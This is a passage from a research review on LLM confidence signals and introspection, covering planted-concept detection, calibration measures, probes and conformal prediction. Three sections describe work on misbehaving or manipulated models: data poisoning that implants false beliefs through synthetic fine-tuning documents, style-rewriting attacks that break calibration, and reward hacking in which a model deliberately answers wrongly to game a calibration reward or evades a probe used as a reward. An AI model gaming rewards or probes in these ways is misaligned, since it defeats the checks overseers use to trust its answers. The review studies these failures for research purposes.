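When a researcher changes a model's activations directly, the text gives an outsider no such clues. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's models that "thoughts" might be planted in their activations. On some trials he added a vector representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on others nothing. He then asked the model whether it noticed anything and, if so, what.

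According to a summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the planted concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. In successful trials, the model reported an intrusion immediately, before its output could have revealed the concept. Naming the concept is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than reporting the intrusion, because a vector for "ocean" makes the word "ocean" more likely even without monitoring.

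Tests of whether a small model notices a planted thought have their own confound, because planting a vector can make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, planted vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and at first measured detection as high as 97%. They then planted the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's preference for "yes" rose by 3.22 logits on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about a planted thought. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same confound in other small models. Lindsey's experiments included control questions of this kind, so the result doesn't directly undermine his findings for much larger models.

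Hahami and colleagues then used tasks that Llama could not solve just by saying "yes" more often. Llama identified which of ten sentences contained the planted vector with up to 88% accuracy, where chance is 10%. It identified the stronger of two planted vectors with up to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Both abilities depended on planting the vector in the first few layers and fell to chance when the researchers planted it much later. Adding a vector to a sentence that early may have much the same effect as altering its words. If so, the model could be noticing strange input rather than monitoring its own processing.

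The output can also understate what a model detects. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had planted a concept. But the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in earlier layers, and these signs weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Disagreement between layers can therefore mark information that is present in the model but missing from its output, as Xie and colleagues suspected for reasoning tasks.

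In related work, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can partly report and shift some of their own activation patterns. These experiments are better evidence that models can access their internal states than forecasts of success are. However, being able to detect a planted concept doesn't imply being able to judge whether an answer is right, or vice versa.

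### Metacognitive efficiency

Comparisons between models also have to account for how well each model does the task. AUROC for confidence tends to be higher on easy tasks, where even a first-order system has low confidence in its few errors. Psychologists correct for this with meta-*d′*, the *d′* that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d′* by the actual *d′* gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means they are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half the sensitivity.

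Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured this for three models on tasks with two possible answers. Two of their results show how the measures can disagree:

| Model and task | *d′* | meta-*d′* | Efficiency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, positive or negative sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Medium, spoken or written source | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

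DeepSeek's ratings separate its right and wrong answers better, so a user choosing which answers to check would prefer them. But DeepSeek had an easier task and used less of the information available to it. The researchers chose these two rows, which come from different tasks, to show the reversal. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed.

Efficiency ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 across the nine combinations of model and task. A value above 1 would have suggested that the ratings were based on evidence not used for the answers, which is possible under second-order and post-decisional theories.

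The ratio suits two-choice tasks but not open questions, which have no *d′* in the usual sense. For trivia, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) instead calculates the share of uncertainty about whether a model's answer is right that its log-probability confidence removes. Of four models, the least accurate, Llama-3-8B-Base, had the most informative confidence (0.30), and the most accurate, Gemma-2-9B, had the least informative (0.15). AUROC ranks the four models in the same order, so this measure corrects for less than meta-*d′* does.

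Grading errors can also distort such rankings. Cacioli's original grading program missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. After he fixed this, Mistral fell from first to third.

A model can separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones by basing its ratings on how hard everyone finds a question, so high efficiency is not evidence of privileged access either. If another model rated the same answers equally well, the first model's ratings would not be evidence of private knowledge, however efficient they were.

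### Testing agreement signals

Layer agreement and output consistency come from a model's own computation, but they may not contain information private to that model. Hard questions might spread the probabilities and delay agreement between layers in every model. The same problem applies to Yax and colleagues' first-person interpretation of consistency tracking.

Given Ashuach and colleagues' results, output consistency would plausibly pass on factual questions, by a small margin. Layer agreement is less promising because it added little to the final output in most comparisons. Under Moran and Whiting's definition, a signal measured at the answer would not count, because the model has already made its attempt. A researcher could meet that definition by measuring output consistency at the end of the question, before the model writes anything.

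A direct test could use two models with the same architecture and similar accuracy but different training data, as in Kadavath and colleagues' comparison. Both models would answer the same factual questions, and the researcher would keep only the questions that exactly one model got right. A signal that reflected only shared difficulty would have an average AUROC of 0.5 across the two models, because it would rank these questions the same way for both, and each question one model got right is one the other got wrong. A higher average would show that the signal carries information specific to each model. Comparing answers with matched final probabilities would then show whether layer agreement adds information beyond those probabilities.

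Even if a researcher can use the signal to pass that test, the model itself might not use it. To find out, the researcher could alter the model's middle layers during the Delegate Game so that they disagree with the final answer, while keeping the answer and its probability unchanged. If the model then delegated more often, but a second model reading the same text did not change its forecast, the decision would depend on information available only inside the first model. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect.

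## Using these signals to decide when to trust an answer

A user or a program can accept a model's answer, ask the model to revise it, or refer the question to a person or another source. The quality of that decision depends on the confidence signal, but also on how often the model is right overall and how serious a mistake would be.

### Accepting, revising or referring

Gemma 3 27B answered about 75.5% of trivia questions correctly. When it gave yes-or-no verdicts on its own answers, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a program that releases only approved answers would release 740 right ones and 167 wrong ones from every 1,000 generated. Accuracy would rise to about 82%, but two-thirds of the errors would still reach the user. The program would withhold 93 answers, 78 of them wrong, so a rejection is much more informative than an approval.

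The program could instead release Gemma's second answers, which were right 79.2% of the time in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. To compare these policies, suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points, and a withheld one scores zero.

| Policy | Right released | Wrong released | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every first answer | 755 | 245 | 510 | 20 | −1,695 |
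| Release every second answer | 792 | 208 | 584 | 168 | −1,288 |
| Release only approved first answers | 740 | 167 | 573 | 239 | −930 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revising is slightly better than withholding when the penalty for a wrong answer is small, but withholding becomes better once the penalty reaches about 1.3 points. Above about 4.4 points, releasing no answers beats every other policy, because answers that are 82% accurate lose more points through errors than they gain. A program facing a penalty that high needs a stricter filter, which requires a graded signal, such as the probability behind the verdict, rather than a single yes or no.

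The accuracy of the released answers also depends on how hard the questions are. If only 300 of 1,000 answers were right, and Gemma approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the program would release 294 right answers and 476 wrong ones. Only 38% of the released answers would be right.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's internal state after it answers, so that it revises an answer only when it seems to have the knowledge to improve it. On trivia questions, this would prevent few wasted attempts at correction, because their probe was only slightly better than chance at predicting which corrections would succeed.

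### Correcting the read-out

Miao and Ungar argue that models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys, and that developers should correct how that information is read out instead of teaching models to be calibrated. To support this, they measured how often Qwen2.5-7B answered each question correctly across 50 samples, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. The probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy, although the prompt asked only for an answer, without mentioning confidence.

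Their method uses such a probe to set the rating that the model states:

1. The probe reads the model's state at the end of the prompt and estimates its chance of answering correctly. A correction fitted on separate labelled questions calibrates this estimate.
2. On another set of questions, the researchers steer the model at many strengths and record the average rating that each strength produces.
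3. For a new question, they look up the strength that should produce a rating equal to the probe's estimate, and apply it while the model rates its confidence.

In Mistral-7B, for example, a strength of −0.5 lowered the average rating on mathematics questions from 64.7 to 51.4, so a question with an estimated 51% chance of success would need a strength of about −0.5.

On mathematics questions, this reduced calibration error from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. An alternative method that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts had calibration errors of 19.5 to 46.3 points.

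The steered rating is essentially the probe's estimate, stated by the model. A program could display that estimate directly without steering the model, but Miao and Ungar's comparison omits this option. It also omits rescaling the model's unsteered ratings with the same labelled questions, which might remove much of the calibration error without a probe. The main results don't include AUROC, so steering may improve only calibration.

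Like other probes, Miao and Ungar's may work partly by detecting which questions are hard. They also tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method needs a separate run for the rating because steering the model while it solved a problem made its answers worse.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Good calibration on past questions doesn't guarantee any particular error rate on new ones. Conformal prediction does, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. It returns a set of answers instead of a single answer, and the set contains a right answer with at least a chosen probability. For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

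1. Collect 99 calibration questions with known answers. Sample several responses to each and give every distinct answer a reliability score *F* between 0 and 1.
2. For each question, calculate 1 − *F* for the right answer with the highest score. If none of the samples is right, set the value to infinity.
3. Sort these 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every sampled answer whose 1 − *F* is at or below the threshold.

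If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its value is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold. When it does, the set contains a right answer. If the threshold is 0.6, the set includes every answer with a reliability of at least 0.4. A program might release the answer when the set contains only one and refer the question when it contains several.

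The guarantee holds even if the reliability score is poor, but a poor score produces large sets of little use. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Sets with one member could be wrong more than 10% of the time if larger sets are wrong less often, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that answers only when the set has one member.

No threshold can recover an answer that the model never samples. In the Volvo B58 example, "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 responses, so no set built from them could contain it. If the right answer is missing from the samples for 12% of the calibration questions, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 10%.

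Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, kept this procedure and changed the reliability score to include information from every layer. They decode each layer as the logit lens does and measure how much the question helps that layer predict the answer *y*:

$$I_\ell = H_\ell(y \mid \text{no question}) - H_\ell(y \mid \text{question})$$

*H* is the average negative log-probability that the layer gives to the answer's tokens. If a layer gives a one-word answer a probability of 0.4 with the question and 0.1 without it, the difference in *H* is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers add up these differences over all the layers and rescale the totals to compare answers to the same question. The final score is the average of the rescaled total and ordinary sample agreement, which is the share of samples that gave the answer.

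They then calibrated the threshold on one academic subject and tested it on another, which breaks the condition the guarantee depends on. Averaged over five models, the share of sets with no right answer was 0.119, compared with 0.144 for an existing method based on outputs. The sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. The gains were smaller when the subject stayed the same. On medical questions, for example, the error rate for Qwen 2.5 7B fell only from 0.232 to 0.226.

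Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not restore the guarantee after a change of subject. The comparison also doesn't show how much the middle layers contribute, because the new score adds a contrast between the answer with and without the question. That contrast might help just as much at the final layer alone.

### Changing the style of a text

Calibration can also fail when someone rewrites a text without changing its facts. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* tested this with three models that labelled news articles as real or fake. The attack used another model to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer or the Sun.

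On the original articles in one dataset, Llama 3 8B was 86.9% accurate, with a calibration error of only 0.016. Under the most damaging attack, its accuracy fell to 37.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Every model fell below 50% on every dataset under its most damaging attack. Confidence stayed near 0.95, and the late layers no longer corrected overconfidence as they had on the original articles.

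Heavy reliance on style would explain the below-chance accuracy, because the attack made style indicate the wrong answer in both classes. The models would then resemble a biased observer in signal detection theory, whose bias affects both choice and confidence. If the misleading style influenced both output probability and agreement between late layers, neither would reveal the error.

Neutral and objective rewrites changed calibration error by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. All the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational style may be unusually uniform. The study also had no control task, such as identifying the topic of the same articles, so it can't rule out that the rewrites impaired the models' reading more generally.

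### False beliefs that look like knowledge

A model can also be confidently wrong because of its training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web documents. The paper did this for 24 claims of varying plausibility, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

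Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were mostly blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The models also used the false claims in related tasks and defended them in arguments with another model. In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference.

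Slocum and colleagues then searched for any linear direction that could reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained probes on all but one topic, and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A linear probe can therefore fail to distinguish a plausible false belief from knowledge, though a more complex classifier might still find a difference.

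A persuasive system prompt alone made the ordinary truth probes classify false claims as true. The prompted models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so the probes had not identified a settled belief. A user-supplied document might mislead a probe in the same way.

Natural errors of this kind may be common where models are used most. Cheang and colleagues sorted questions by the popularity of their subject on Wikipedia. Misleading associations caused about 1% of Llama 3 8B's errors on the least popular subjects and about 29% on the most popular. Mixing these errors into the training and test data lowered the AUROC of the internal probes from about 0.9 to 0.8, so a detector's reported accuracy depends on which errors its test contains.

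In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by whether rewording the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings ever produced the right answer. They tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on two open models. Detectors that used the model's written doubts were best at finding answers that expressed uncertainty. Detectors that read internal states were best at finding errors that none of these changes had corrected. Sampling-based methods were best at correcting errors that some of these changes could fix, as expected, since those errors vary from sample to sample.

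Giving the model permission to say "I don't know" appeared to reduce persistent, confident errors from 36% to 4% of all wrong answers. However, the researchers counted an error as uncertain if the model expressed doubt under even one of the many variations, so a user who asks once should expect a smaller benefit. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods, whose results varied widely, missed an average of 50.4% of the confident errors that remained. This fits the pattern that errors that persist even when the model may say "I don't know" are also hard to detect.

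### A test on medical diagnoses

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) tested whether a model's confidence separates its right diagnoses from its wrong ones. The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, classified 45 invented patient descriptions as pointing to either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some descriptions were clear, some contained conflicting evidence, and others left out important information. Each appeared in three prompt formats, for a total of 135 trials.

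In the 108 trials with a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.876. Its average confidence was 78.4%, so overall it was underconfident. In the 27 trials where the evidence favoured neither diagnosis, it always reported that it needed more information.

The AUROC is based on only seven errors. Five occurred in the nine trials where moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline conflicted with signs of depression. The model was 44.4% accurate in those trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. The other two errors occurred when this evidence was moderate and some information was missing. With so few errors from so few patients, the AUROC could easily be much higher or lower in another sample.

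The averages also show why a cut-off is hard to choose. The model was always right about cases with moderate evidence for depression and some missing information, but its average confidence in them was only 71.1%, slightly lower than in the group with most of the errors. A threshold strict enough to refer most of the error-prone cases would probably refer many correct ones too. Nazzal describes the study as a pilot, and its results don't show how the model would perform on real patients. The study does illustrate how a model can have a good overall AUROC and still be overconfident about one kind of case.

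### Reasoning models and agents

Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may better predict when it will fail. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including several reasoning models, to complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves on seven scales. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. Each model's best scale beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 AUROC points, where 100 is perfect. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most useful for recalling facts.

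Choosing the best of seven scales after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. Effort ratings may also reflect how hard a task is for any model, but they would still help a user decide which answers to check.

When an agent carries out a task over many steps, a later step can treat an earlier guess as fact. If each of ten steps is 95% reliable and errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for passing uncertainty from one step to the next. An agent passes on several candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed version of the hidden state behind it. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights without writing out further reasoning.

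On yes-or-no questions about short passages, Qwen3 8B with this method answered 83.1% correctly. After the researchers discarded the 30% of answers with the highest estimated risk, accuracy rose to 91.9%. With a rival method that keeps written explanations of its uncertainty, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.6%. The new method was already more accurate before filtering, which accounts for much of its advantage afterward. It also identified errors better, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.70, and used the fewest tokens on average in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

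The network learned from questions with known answers, so ordinary supervised training may explain part of the gain. But Shi and colleagues found that the hidden states helped agents recover from errors more than answer probabilities alone did. The experiments were controlled exchanges of evidence about single questions, so the method still needs testing on long tasks where an agent takes actions.

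### When a signal becomes a training target

Developers may want to reward a model for high confidence or good calibration, but doing so can destroy the link between a signal and correctness. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard tests already encourage overconfidence by rewarding guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Some training methods reward self-certainty, which measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, much like output consistency. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, cites work in which maximising confidence improved reasoning, which is plausible when confident answers are usually right. But self-certainty doesn't depend on correctness, and *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) warns that maximising it may also strengthen confidence in faulty reasoning. *Learning to Reason with Selective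 Internal Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that maximising self-certainty can cause entropy collapse, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. Once self-certainty is close to its maximum for both right and wrong answers, it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

Rewarding agreement among samples carries a similar risk. If 12 of 20 samples name the BMW Group as the maker of the Volvo B58, a reward for matching the majority pushes the model towards giving that wrong answer all 20 times.

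Rewarding accurate confidence ratings can fail in a less obvious way. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a badly designed reward can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that its confidence is accurate. Suppose the reward is 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.76 by reporting 0.6. It can earn 1 by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence. Adding a point for each right answer removes the incentive in this example. With a chance *p* of being right, an honest model then earns an average of

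$$p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2$$

which is never less than the 1 point for a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues found that models did exploit flawed rewards on some practical datasets, and that reward schemes designed to remove the incentive resisted this.

Probes can also supply rewards for training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses them to detect invented names and other details, and to grade the model's corrections. Training could, however, change the activations in ways that raise the probe's score without making the answers more accurate. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score is part of the reward, as long as no gradient passes through the probe. Such a gradient would show how to adjust each activation to raise the score. Without it, training has only the score to work from, which makes it harder, but not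 impossible, for the model to learn to produce misleading activations.

*Honesty Is a Race* also reports that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning remained informative in models that gave the same verdict every time after training. Training had damaged the output more than the internal signal. A developer who trains on one signal should therefore keep a second signal out of training and check both against questions with known answers.

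### Choosing a signal

Which signals a user can choose often depends on their access to the model and the compute available. Once fitted, a probe takes little compute to run. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), applying one took under half a millisecond, though the method also needs a separate model to process the response. A probe on the answering model can instead reuse activations the model has already computed. Sampling 20 answers requires about 20 times as much generation as a single answer.

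| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Tracks best | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer agreement | Activations from every layer | Decoding each layer, and a batch of similar questions to correct its bias | How early the network settles on an answer | Adds little to the final probabilities, and can be high when earlier text repeats an error |
| Output consistency | Probabilities of all the options | Almost none | How firmly the model favours one option | High for firmly held false beliefs |
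| Sample agreement | Repeated text answers | One full answer per sample | Errors that vary between attempts | Misses errors that recur in every sample |
| Log-probability confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | Correctness on multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning | Splits probability among different wordings, and is often near certainty after written reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A short rating | Whether the model will stand by its answer | Often too high, and sometimes barely related to correctness |
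| Yes-or-no verdict | Text only | A short second prompt | Errors the model can recognise on rereading | Gemma approved 68% of its wrong trivia answers |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Training, then very little per answer | Correctness on questions like those in its training data | Can fail on new kinds of question and on plausible false beliefs |
| Layer-wise information with sample agreement | Activations from every layer, with and without the question | Several samples and extra processing of each | Which sampled answers to keep when the subject changes | Cannot recover an unsampled answer, and has no guarantee after a change of subject |
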